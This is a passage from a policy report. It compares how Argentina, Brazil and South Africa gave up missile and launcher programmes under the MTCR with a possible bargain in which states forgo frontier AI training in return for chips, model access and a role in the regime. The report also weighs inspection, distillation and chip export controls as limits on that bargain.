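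CONAE insisted in 2008 that the Tronador had started from scratch. But researchers told the newspaper *Perfil* that VENG and its partners employed engineers from the Condor II, some of whom had come back from the United States for the project. Rocket skills had therefore survived 15 years in which Argentina had no large rocket project. They may soon be lost, because few of CONAE's current specialists can have worked on the Condor II. Most were between 45 and 55 in 2026, so they were 20 or younger when Menem cancelled the missile.

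By 2016 CONAE planned to burn kerosene and liquid oxygen in the Tronador II's lower stage, a combination poorly suited to a missile. It tested the other systems on smaller rockets. The VEx-1, which the Centro Tecnológico Aeroespacial's *VEX1* (2026) describes, had one stage and an engine with a thrust of three tonnes, a thirtieth of what the Tronador II's lower stage would need. It used storable propellants, as the Scud does. The test record was mixed:

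- **VEx-1A, February 2014:** The rocket fell back just after lift-off. CONAE said nothing in public until *Clarín* reported an explosion. It then confirmed the fall, denied the explosion and called the test "positive", according to El Cronista's *El Gobierno confirmó que su nuevo cohete cayó apenas despegó*.
- **VEx-1B, later in 2014:** The rocket made a successful suborbital flight from Punta Indio, on the coast of Buenos Aires province, according to iProUP's *Argentina potencia que firmas trabajan en industria espacial* (2021).
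- **A third test rocket, 2017:** The launch seems to have failed.

CONAE also kept quiet about the 2007 flight, and the public learned of it through La Nación's sources. An agency that hides its test launches gives other governments less reason to trust a civilian launcher, even though the Tronador has never had a military customer and senior officers and the defence ministry wanted no involvement in it in 2007.

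Government support was intermittent. El Heraldo's *Una empresa del Estado argentino promete lanzar cohetes al espacio en 2029* says that the project stopped in 2015, although the launch in 2017 suggests that some work continued. President Alberto Fernández's government restarted it. Aviacionline's *Tronador II el lanzador satelital argentino recibe financiación estatal* (2022) reported that CONAE and VENG signed a contract on 3 October 2022 for 9,730 million pesos, about $62 million, to develop a prototype and the most urgent infrastructure. This was almost exactly the sum Varotto had wanted 24 years earlier. Engine tests followed, including one on 1 August 2023 that the local news site Noticias Monte Hermoso described as successful.

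The work stopped again under Javier Milei, who became president in December 2023 and cut public spending sharply. By early 2026, Letra P reported, the Tronador project lacked the money to keep operating, while officials were helping Epic Aerospace, a private start-up that planned to develop suborbital rockets at CONAE's facilities. The launcher was not among CONAE's three main projects for the year, which were the SABIA-Mar satellite with Brazil, a ground station in Antarctica and ATENEA, according to Diario Huarpe's *La Conae cumple 35 años con la mira puesta en la Luna* (2026).

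In the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Proyecto de Resolución* (2026), two opposition deputies asked the government to explain itself. They said it had cancelled the Tronador in practice, CONAE's staff had shrunk from about 300 to 250, and the agency's budget had fallen from 70.0 billion pesos in 2025 to 42.0 billion in 2026, before a further cut of 4.4 billion. They put the total loss at more than 53%, but their own figures give a loss of 46%. They may have mistaken the share that remained, nearly 54%, for the share lost, though inflation would make the real loss larger than 46%.

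The Air Force has meanwhile resumed launching sounding rockets, research rockets of the kind Argentina flew in the 1960s. It launched two in 2025 and two more in 2026, one with a lighter motor and one designed to let the crew recover its payload (0223's *Espectacular video* (2026)).

### The VLS and the first Alcântara agreement

Brazil kept its VLS launcher when it joined the MTCR, but never got it to work. The rocket failed on its first flight in 1997 and again in 1999. In August 2003 a third rocket exploded on the pad at Alcântara during launch preparations and killed 21 technicians. SpaceNews, an American trade publication, reports that Brazil later cancelled the programme.

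The causes of the rocket's failures matter to the dispute over withheld technology. In 1997 one of the four first-stage motors did not ignite, in 1999 the second stage failed, and in 2003 a first-stage motor ignited on the ground. Brazil made its own solid motors, while the embargo had mainly hurt its work on guidance. The rocket never flew long enough to show whether its guidance worked.

Brazil also hoped to earn money from foreign rockets at Alcântara. In 1996 it gave the job of selling launches there to Infraero, the state airport company, and seventeen firms showed interest, including Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Monserrat Filho and Leister, in *Brazil-USA Agreement on Alcantara Launching Center*, describe how the first big deal collapsed. Infraero was negotiating with Fiat Avio of Italy and two Ukrainian firms over launches of Ukraine's Tsyklon-4 rocket. Fiat Avio invited the American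 company Motorola to join with its satellites, and Motorola consulted the US government, as American law required. Washington then sent Italy an informal note advising against the deal, and the partners lost interest.

By then Brazil had belonged to the MTCR for more than two years. The Americans still said they would negotiate about Alcântara only if Brazil gave up the VLS, and Brazil refused. Talks started only after President Cardoso visited Washington in June 1999. Vann Van Diepen, then at the State Department, led the American side. The two governments signed a technology safeguards agreement on 18 April 2000.

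An agreement of this kind sets out how the host country must treat foreign rockets and satellites on its soil. The host can offer the site, provide services and charge for them, but it can't learn how the rocket works. Under the 2000 text:

- Brazil had to provide separate areas for American equipment, and only people authorised by the US government could control access to them.
- American officials could inspect these areas without notice and monitor them by camera.
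- Brazilian officials could not open sealed containers, and had to rely on a written list of the contents.
- If Brazilians found debris from a launch, they had to return it without studying or photographing it.
- Brazil could not spend its income from American launches on developing rockets or drones.
- It could not accept significant equipment, technology, staff or money for Alcântara from countries outside the MTCR, unless the United States agreed.

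The first four terms protect the rocket's owner, and most owners would want similar ones. The last two go further by limiting what Brazil could do with its own money and partners. Monserrat Filho and Leister point out that the rule on income would have been nearly impossible to enforce, since nobody can trace a particular payment once it enters the national budget. They read it as a political gesture against the VLS. One American diplomat told the Brazilians that they had the right to build their rocket but "the US has the right to contribute nothing to it".

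The United States gave fairly little in return. It said it intended to approve the export licences that companies would need, but kept the right to refuse them. Unlike American agreements with China and Russia, the agreement did not cap the number of launches. Ronaldo Sardenberg, who in 1995 had expected MTCR membership to bring German help with the VLS, signed the agreement as science minister and called it a "historical event". Monserrat Filho and Leister doubted that France had accepted such strict terms for launching American satellites from French Guiana, though they did not compare the two texts.

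Brazil's Senate refused to ratify the agreement because it restricted Brazilian officials' access to parts of their own spaceport. Brazil instead formed a joint venture with Ukraine to launch the same Ukrainian rocket, by then usually called the Cyclone-4. Brazil ended the venture in 2015 after financial and technical problems.

### The 2019 agreement and launches since

Brazil and the United States signed a second safeguards agreement on 18 March 2019, during President Jair Bolsonaro's visit to Washington, and Brazil's Congress approved it later that year. It lets American companies bring their rockets to the Alcântara launch site under American safeguards. When the two countries signed it, no rocket had reached orbit from the site.

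SpaceNews doubted that this would change. Only one American company, Vector, had publicly said it was considering the site, and the company had never attempted an orbital launch. Satellite operators also increasingly wanted orbits that pass near the poles, for which a site on the equator has no advantage. Scott Pace, who ran the White House's National Space Council, expected the agreement to matter more for satellites and aerospace parts than for launches.

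The best-known launches since then have been those of the South Korean company Innospace, which flew a suborbital test rocket from Alcântara in March 2023. Its first orbital rocket failed soon after lift-off in December 2025. By then, after a quarter of a century of negotiation, the site was open to foreign companies, but no satellite had reached orbit from it.

### South Africa without a launcher

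South Africa's first satellite, SunSat, reached orbit in February 1999 on a US Air Force Delta II rocket, according to FAS. Stellenbosch University had built the satellite. The launch fits Chow's advice that established launching countries carry other countries' satellites, but one launch more than three years after South Africa joined the MTCR is weak evidence that the country was rewarded for joining.

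South Africa still has no satellite launcher. A group at the University of KwaZulu-Natal has flown small research rockets from the Overberg range, where the missile flew in 1989, and hopes to develop a small launcher eventually, but it is still far from replacing the RSA rockets. FAS judges that South African industry could still build medium- to long-range missiles, so the country seems to lack a launcher more by choice than because of a shortage of engineers.

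### Which benefits arrived

| | Satellites and data | Launch services | Launcher technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Arrived, through NASA and Italy | Arrived, on American and Russian rockets | Did not arrive |
| Brazil | Arrived, partly through China | Arrived for its satellites; few foreign customers came to Alcântara | Some German help with smaller rockets |
| South Africa | A satellite of its own making | Arrived, on an American rocket | Did not arrive |

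Satellites were the easiest benefit to provide because NASA could build one with Argentina at little risk of spreading missile technology. It is harder to show that the MTCR had much to do with satellite cooperation. Brazil developed an Earth observation satellite with China, which was not a member, and began that work while the embargo on the VLS was in force. The evidence that a satellite was a reward is strongest for Argentina, because the embassy had explicitly linked the country's satellite to the missile.

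Argentina and Brazil also had little trouble getting their own satellites launched, and by 2018 Argentina could buy a launch from SpaceX. Brazil found it much harder to attract foreign rockets to its Alcântara launch site. The United States had no reason to block the launch of a Brazilian satellite, but it had several reasons to worry about the site's income and about who might examine the equipment there.

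Brazil had most wanted launcher technology, which the United States was least willing to share. The United States instead demanded that Brazil give up its VLS launcher. This broke no formal promise, but the American policy change of 1993 had given Brazil reason to expect a better answer. Argentina had less reason to complain, because its government had asked mainly for help with debt and permission to buy advanced technology.

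### Withheld technology or lack of money

Argentines argued about this again in September 2026, when Noel de Castro, an Argentine who hopes to fly as an astronaut with NASA, questioned how much the country had spent on the Tronador. Héctor Luis Carletti answered her in *El Proyecto Tronador exige más que una mirada contable* (2026), a Perfil article that Abel (2026) reprinted on the website AgendAR. Carletti said the project was training engineers in technologies that no country transfers and that non-proliferation rules protect. He also said Argentina had no experience with complete liquid-fuel engines, no certified aerospace suppliers and no suitable test stands, and had to develop all three itself.

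Carletti gives a reasonable account of why a launcher costs so much in Argentina, but it doesn't show that export controls stopped the Tronador. Most of what he lists is missing industry, which a country has to pay for even if foreigners will sell it parts. Argentina's spending also looks very small in his comparisons. The largest contract for the Tronador was worth $62 million, while the American Vanguard project cost about $1.1 billion in today's money to put a 1.4 kg satellite into orbit in 1958. NASA promised SpaceX $278 million in 2006, before the company had reached orbit. He also cites a $1.6 billion contract, but NASA awarded that one after SpaceX's first successful orbital flight.

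The timing also supports the domestic explanation. Work slowed when Argentine governments cut funding and picked up when they restored it, and no account of these stoppages mentions a refused export licence. When the United States loosened its policy on launcher exports in January 2025, the Tronador was already short of money, so Argentina could not benefit from the change.

The controls may still have harmed the Tronador in ways that are hard to see. A project that must develop every valve and sensor itself takes longer and is easier for the next government to cancel. But the controls on the Condor II left a record of seized parts and prosecutions, and no similar record has emerged for the Tronador.

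Brazil has a much better case. The embargo held back its guidance work before 1995, and after Brazil joined the regime, Alcântara lost its first large customer because of American pressure. Yet the VLS failed because of its motors, and the venture with Ukraine, an MTCR member willing to bring complete rockets to Brazil, ended because of financial and engineering problems. Germany's space agency also helped Brazil's Air Force institute develop the VSB-30, a sounding rocket that first flew in 2004, and later worked with it on a small launcher. Members other than the United States were therefore willing to give some help.

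American opposition probably delayed Brazil by several years and deprived it of a good deal of launch income. It is unlikely to have caused the VLS to fail, because a rocket with better foreign guidance would still have had the same motors.

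## The case for a similar exchange over frontier AI

A state that stopped training the most capable AI models could still use models that others had built, much as Argentina, Brazil and South Africa used other countries' rockets. The exchange could work even better for AI than it did for rockets, because using a model costs far less than making one and most states already depend on a few foreign chip suppliers.

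The comparison with the missile cases is this report's own. None of the proposals below seems to use the Condor II or the three countries' entry into the MTCR as a precedent. The AI literature draws mainly on nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from it. She looked only for nuclear cases, so she could have missed works that use the missile ones. A draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

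### Why a state might accept

The strongest argument is that a state can have most of the benefits of AI without training frontier models. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, put the cost of computing power for many frontier applications at around $100 million, while a single use of a finished model may cost a few cents. A hospital or tax office needs a good model at a fair price, and where the model was trained matters little.

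A middle-sized state's own frontier programme may also be a poor investment, as Chow thought Brazil's launcher was. The largest data centres in 2025 had the computing capacity of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A state with a tenth of that capacity would probably spend a great deal to train models weaker than those it could rent. It might still want a model that handles its own language and laws well, but adapting an existing model usually takes much less computing than training a new one.

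The state's suppliers could also end its programme without compensating the state. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. China is building its own supply chain, which gives some buyers an alternative, much as Russia gave Brazil one. But a state that depends on the American supply chain is about as exposed as Argentina was when it relied on Consen. Argentina negotiated after the Consen network had collapsed, when it had little left to trade. AI chips last only a few years, so a state that waits too long would also have less to offer.

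The leading AI powers have their own reasons to offer such an exchange. Each additional frontier laboratory is another competitor that may neglect safety to keep up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Stafford and Trager that formal guarantees to share the benefits can persuade some weaker states to leave the race.

Finally, the short life of chips could make the bargain easier to keep. A state that gave up frontier training would need new chips every few years, and its suppliers could stop sending them if it cheated. If the suppliers broke their word, the state could threaten to resume training while its existing chips still worked. Argentina could make no comparable threat after it shipped its missile parts to Spain.

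### What the published proposals offer

Three proposals combine restraint with benefits, but they ask different states to hold back.

The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that every country stop frontier AI work, with the United States and China leading. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the agreement, a middle-sized state would give up its frontier work knowing that the leaders had stopped too.

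The main inducement in this draft is the right to go on using chips. Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. The wording resembles the MTCR's Guidelines, but those make no exception for members, so the draft would give a new member a definite benefit that Argentina did not get. The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment, which a member could buy only if the United States and China agreed. It also doesn't entitle members to use each other's models.

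O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, offers a wider choice of benefits for a smaller sacrifice. He takes his title from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate frontier AI at home instead of renouncing it, and would keep high-risk systems out of non-members' hands. The states that gain most from AI would owe benefits to the others, which could choose among:

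- subsidised access to frontier models
- help in adapting models to local needs
- computing capacity reserved for running models
- training and other help in building up their own expertise
- cash

O'Keefe wants the recipients to take the lead in defining these benefits, partly because some people in poorer countries feel that similar nuclear programmes fell short of their promises. He also warns that a state might collect chips and model weights and then leave the arrangement. That is a good reason to supply access to a model, which the owner can withdraw, instead of a copy.

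The proposal closest to the missile bargains is what Emery-Xu and colleagues call NPT+. A few powers would keep advanced AI and agree on norms for its use, and the rest would go without the underlying technology in return for economic compensation. The powers could also give the others access to their models through an API, which lets users send requests to a model running on its owner's computers. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that this would divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots", and suggest that the have-nots might need security guarantees as well as money. They cite the MTCR as an example of export control, which can work without the consent of the states it affects, but do not discuss how states came to join the regime.

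The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed a looser version of the same idea in its advice on AI exports. It recommended that the United States support useful AI applications abroad to reduce other countries' demand for "sovereign frontier compute", meaning their own computing power for frontier AI. It named the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Brazil among the partners. The proposal would not require them to renounce anything, but one of its aims is to make the United States the preferred supplier, which suggests that the United States could have a commercial reason to offer the exchange.

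States have also been willing to join an American-led group on AI in 2026. An opinion essay, Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same diplomatic framework within 48 hours in January. The participation of two such unlikely partners suggests that membership has some appeal, though joining is a much smaller step than closing a laboratory.

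### What the exchange would contain

A state would need to know exactly which training it was giving up. Scher and colleagues measure training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and set these limits:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² FLOP | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
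| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |

These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover a good deal of training that is no longer at the frontier. The draft sets a low limit because better methods keep getting more out of each operation, and for the same reason it restricts research into more capable general-purpose AI and more efficient chips. A state that was giving up only frontier development could still reasonably ask for a higher limit.

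Under the draft, the state would keep many civilian uses of AI. Members could run existing models, including those trained above the limit before the agreement, and research specific uses such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling. The draft rests partly on a judgement from August 2025 that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. Negotiators would have to check whether that still holds for the models of their own day.

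The supplies should be part of the agreement. In the missile cases, the benefits came from separate and often vague promises. An AI agreement could instead specify how many chips the state may buy each year, which models it may use, at what price and from what date. Chow suggested a similar promise for satellite launches.

A say in the regime's decisions is harder to arrange. MTCR membership gave Argentina a veto over Brazil's entry. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would form the initial Executive Council and decide by consensus. Other members could propose amendments, attend a review conference every three years and send a representative to the division that defines restricted research, but the council could ignore their proposals. The council would be kept small so that it could change the rules quickly as AI develops.

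That seems too little for a state that has closed its laboratory. It might let others set the technical limits, but it would want a vote on who receives supplies and when a member loses them. O'Keefe makes a related proposal for procedures to check the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". The history of nuclear diplomacy also suggests that states care about having a say. Hatz reports Boudreaux's conclusion that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to secure American dominance.

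Some states might be better off following an AI regime's rules without joining it, as Israel does with the MTCR. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, whose diplomatic status makes membership difficult, could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections.

Unlike the MTCR, the AI exchange would need inspectors. The draft calls for a technical body to watch large clusters continuously, using inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use. The United States and China would also run their own checks, and inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. O'Keefe would rely on experts from an international organisation, reviews by other members and the most powerful members' intelligence services. Either system would resemble the safeguards that the Radical deputies wanted for Falda del Carmen.

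Leaving the agreement would be much harder than leaving the MTCR. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other states could respond with sabotage or military force. A cautious government would want the suppliers to face some penalty too, such as having to pay compensation if they cut off a state that had kept its side of the agreement.

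### A state with 10,000 chips

A middle-sized state's defence ministry might run a national AI laboratory with a civilian branch that builds medical and language tools, a military branch, and a shared cluster of 10,000 H100s bought abroad. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips alone would have cost a little over $300 million.

At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The whole cluster performs 10¹⁹ per second, and the time it needs to reach their limit is

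10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours.

In a year the laboratory could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 100 times as many as it took to train DeepSeek-V3. It would still be well behind companies with ten times as many chips, but it would have a substantial capability to give up. A group of 16 chips, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored, would need two years to reach the limit.

| | Argentina's terms | Brazil's terms | South Africa's terms |
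|---|---|---|---|
| The cluster | Goes to a new civilian agency | Stays with the civilian branch | The state sells or destroys it |
| Frontier training | Ends | Continues for civilian purposes | Ends |
| Military branch | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Staff | Move to the agency | Civilian staff stay | Look for other work |
| Civilian AI use | On the state's own chips | On its own chips and models | Bought from foreign companies |
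| Time needed to resume frontier training | Days or weeks, if the inspectors leave | None | Probably many months, to buy and install chips |

Under a deal like Argentina's, the state would close the defence ministry's laboratory and give the computing cluster to a civilian agency, which would run existing models for hospitals, universities and local companies. Inspectors would take the unfinished frontier models and the plans for training them. The engineers would have useful work, like the Condor II engineers who built a satellite in Córdoba.

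The hardest question would be which equipment to convert and which to remove. At Falda del Carmen, that question concerned the fuel mixer and the grinder, and in a data centre it would concern the fast network between the chips. With 2025 methods, training a model needs far more communication between chips than running one, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slower cables could leave a cluster able to run models but not train them. The agency would keep nearly all the civilian value of its chips. But someone could put the fast cables back, so the inspectors would have to stay.

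They would also need an accurate inventory before the rewards began. The draft gives members 120 days to declare and consolidate their chips, four times as long as Menem's decree allowed for the Condor II. If the old laboratory hid 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, it could still reach the 10²⁴ limit with them in about 12 days. The hidden chips would still work as a smaller cluster, unlike the launchers and guidance parts that the Argentine Air Force kept back, which were of little use without the rest of the missile.

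The state would give up the least under terms like Brazil's. It would close the military branch, put a civilian ministry in charge of the laboratory and pass a law controlling exports of chips and model weights. To be effective, the law would have to stop the laboratory from publishing the weights of its best models, since that exports them to everyone. Frontier training would continue, as Brazil continued to build its VLS launcher.

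A state that accepted these terms would renounce military AI development but keep frontier AI. This would fit O'Keefe's framework, under which members would regulate frontier AI, but the draft agreement would forbid the state to train frontier AI unless it obtained an exception. The terms would give other countries little reassurance, because a general model trained for hospitals can often help an army as well.

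On South Africa's terms, the state would close the laboratory, sell the chips or have inspectors certify their destruction, and buy AI services from abroad. This would reassure other countries most and save the cost of replacing the chips. But the state would then depend on foreign companies to use AI as well as to develop it. A foreign government could cut off AI services to the state's hospitals and tax offices as well as its researchers. The state should therefore ask for long contracts with more than one supplier, and for some of the reserved computing capacity that O'Keefe proposes, preferably located within its borders.

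The exchange would also need a plan for the staff. South Africa had no such plan. Scher and colleagues point to a better precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful research. A national AI laboratory has far fewer people than the Soviet weapons programme had, so paying for its staff's next jobs would be a small part of the cost of the exchange.

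The terms the state got would probably depend, as Brazil's did, on how much the others needed it and how long it could wait. A state with 10,000 imported chips can't wait long, because they are ageing and it can't replace them by itself. The Netherlands or South Korea would be in a much stronger position, since other countries need Dutch machines and South Korean memory chips to make AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect that states with such leverage might join the Executive Council.

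For the state without such leverage, Argentina's terms with permanent inspectors seem to be the best realistic offer. They preserve civilian use on the state's own chips and give other countries more assurance than Brazil's terms would. The state could protect itself further by carrying out the terms in steps. It could close the military branch when it signs, stop frontier training when its access to foreign models begins, and replace the fast network only when the first new chips arrive.

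## Where the comparison with AI may fail

An exchange over frontier AI works only if a state can use models without developing them, and if suppliers can withhold what development needs. The state also has to stay out of development once it has stopped, be able to bear what it loses by doing so, and trust its suppliers' promises. Each condition is open to doubt. The doubt about promises now has a real case behind it. In June 2026 the US government ordered an American company to cut off every foreign user of its two best models.

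### Using a model and developing one

A customer who uses a model can often change it too. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, and distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Both are ordinary commercial practices that can also adapt a civilian tool for other uses. Open-weight models make civilian and other uses even harder to separate, because a state that had closed its laboratory could download the newest model and resume its work from there.

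That model would not be far behind the frontier. On 29 May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a longer lag for a test of visual reasoning, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer one for cyber tasks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, which count the days that open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores.

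| Source | What it compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, an American model | 177 days |

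A state that gave up frontier training would therefore lose roughly three to seven months of capability, whereas cancelling the Condor II left Argentina with no medium-range missile. The small loss makes the exchange easier for the state to accept, but it gives neighbours little reassurance, because an army could still do a lot with a six-month-old model.

For some military purposes, the state wouldn't need the weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute put plain questions about weapons to public models from four American developers. Every model produced information that US arms-export law would probably restrict, in at least one weapon category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so this is weak evidence that the models could teach someone to make a missile. Still, a general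 model may need only different instructions to serve a military purpose, while a space launcher needs at least a re-entry vehicle before it can serve as a missile.

Distillation is also cheap enough to hide. Suppose a ministry buys 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of a frontier model's output. At an assumed price of $10 per million, this costs $1 million. It then trains a model with 40 billion parameters on them. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the ministry needs

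6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹¹ = 2.4 × 10²² operations.

This is about a quarter of the limit that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would set on further training of an existing model. Sixteen H100s, the largest group of chips the draft leaves unmonitored, could do the work in about 17 days. The supplier might notice the purchase, but a whole country's ordinary use could conceal it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, 400 times as many.

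The ministry's model would probably be weaker than the one it copied. Suppliers are also making distillation harder by hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning, and Anthropic described new defences in October 2026, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware).

Defenders of an exchange can answer that it needs to restrict only large training runs. The MTCR's members wanted fewer states to have missiles. An AI exchange could instead aim for fewer laboratories racing to build the next model, and a state that fine-tunes an earlier model isn't in that race. This seems right, but such an exchange would not keep dangerous capabilities from the state that renounced frontier training, as long as laboratories elsewhere published models only months behind the frontier.

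An experiment could test how well a limit on training separates use from development. Several teams would get the best open-weight model, 10²³ operations for further training and an ordinary customer's access to a frontier model. If they caught up with the frontier on cyber tasks, for example, the limit would fail in the field where it matters most. If they stayed months behind, negotiators could rely on it, at least until methods improved.

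### Chips as a point of control

Argentina's suppliers could hold up the Condor II because it needed parts that few firms made. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, makes the case that nobody has such a hold over AI. A group of suppliers can deny a technology to others only if it controls something they can't get elsewhere. For nuclear weapons this is plutonium or enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which falls short for several reasons:

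- Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China.
- The dominance of TSMC, ASML and Nvidia is temporary, because Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up.
- Better methods get more out of each chip.
- People can copy technical knowledge and trained models without limit, which they can't do with uranium.
- If open-weight models are good enough for most business and military work, states have less need for large stocks of chips in the first place.

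Rocket technology, like AI, had no equivalent of plutonium, yet the embargo on Brazil nearly halted the VLS. Controls on chips could also add enough delay and expense to make an offer attractive, even if they could not stop a determined state forever. But delay matters less with AI in one respect, because a missile force needs a factory that keeps producing, while a state that gets enough chips for a few months can train a model and keep it.

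The United States tightened its export controls with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls wants to stop companies from getting round the existing limits by renting chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). American officials used a similar method in the 1980s when they targeted the Condor II's European suppliers.

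The threshold for "significant" is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. The rule may hold back a laboratory that wants 100,000 chips, but its threshold is far too high to enforce a renunciation on the draft's terms.

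Early signs of the November rule's effect are mixed. Tom's Hardware relays reports that Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases for lack of chips while data centres elsewhere in Asia have spare capacity. It suggests the Chinese lag could grow to nine months if American laboratories also stop distillation. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind in early December. Its developer probably did most of the training before the rule took effect, so this is weak evidence that the rule has failed.

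The same article also puts Kimi K3.1 Pro further behind than Raschka does. On one widely used index, Kimi scores 47 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65. Both measurements could be right if the best models improved a lot in three months, but the index's publisher had also just changed its method, which may explain some of the difference.

How far Chinese models lag behind the frontier during 2027 should settle much of this dispute. If the lag widens to nine months and stays there, American suppliers still control something that Chinese laboratories need. A second test is DeepSeek's attempt to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. A model trained entirely on Chinese chips that stayed within four months of the frontier would show that the United States and its allies could no longer withhold what a programme needs from a state willing to buy from China. They would then need China's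 help to make an exchange work.

### Copied weights and remaining skills

When a country gives up a missile, inspectors can look for it. Two of the Condor II's launchers turned up in a shed, and the motors in Iraq had serial numbers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could watch a laboratory delete its models and never learn that someone had kept a copy.

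Export law helps only a little. Models almost always cross borders as intangible transfers, which authorities struggle to detect without special audits and digital forensics, as SIPRI points out. Export controls also generally exempt software in the public domain, so a laboratory that publishes its weights largely escapes them. The American rule of November 2026 removed the control category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and nobody had ever enforced.

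Skills are even harder to give up. Some of the Condor II's engineers returned from the United States after about 15 years to work on the Tronador. Hatz describes Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Soviet spies obtained its secrets despite wartime security. Ord concluded that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory.

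A solid-fuel rocket motor can stay ready to fire for years, but AI models lose their value quickly. If open-weight models are four months behind the frontier, a hidden copy of a frontier model is no better after four months than one anyone can download. A middle-sized state's own model would probably start behind the frontier and lose its advantage sooner.

This answer works only while frontier AI keeps improving. If every country stopped frontier training, as Scher and colleagues propose, a hidden copy would keep its value as long as the halt lasted. A hidden copy is therefore a serious problem for a worldwide halt, but a small one for a bargain with one state.

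In either case, an engineer with a hidden model and no large cluster can't do much to train its successor, so keeping track of chips matters more than any promise to delete files. A register of chips would help. The Vanguard USA reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Argentina's civilian space agency waited years for a comparable account of what the Air Force owned.

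Two trials would show how lasting a renunciation could be. In the first, a laboratory would hide a copy of a model and inspectors would try to find it. In the second, engineers who had not worked on frontier models for two years would try to restart a programme from published weights and methods. If the engineers needed only a few weeks after getting the chips, other states would have to treat the renunciation as a pause. If they needed a year, other states would have about as much warning as they could expect from a country converting a liquid-fuel launcher into a missile.

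### What a state would be giving up

Menem gave up a stalled missile that had already lost its paying customers, whereas the leading AI laboratories are in a very different position. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a 2026 funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and Cloutier and colleagues put its annualised revenue above $65 billion. The whole Condor II agreement with Egypt was for $3.2 billion. American laboratories are also private companies, so a government that closed one would have to deal with its owners. Menem could dispose of a military factory by decree.

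No other country could offer the United States enough to make up for stopping AI development. China's laboratories are further behind, but its government is unlikely to trade away its chance of catching up. If the two countries ever stop, it will probably be because each wants the other to stop, which makes nuclear arms control a better comparison than the Condor II.

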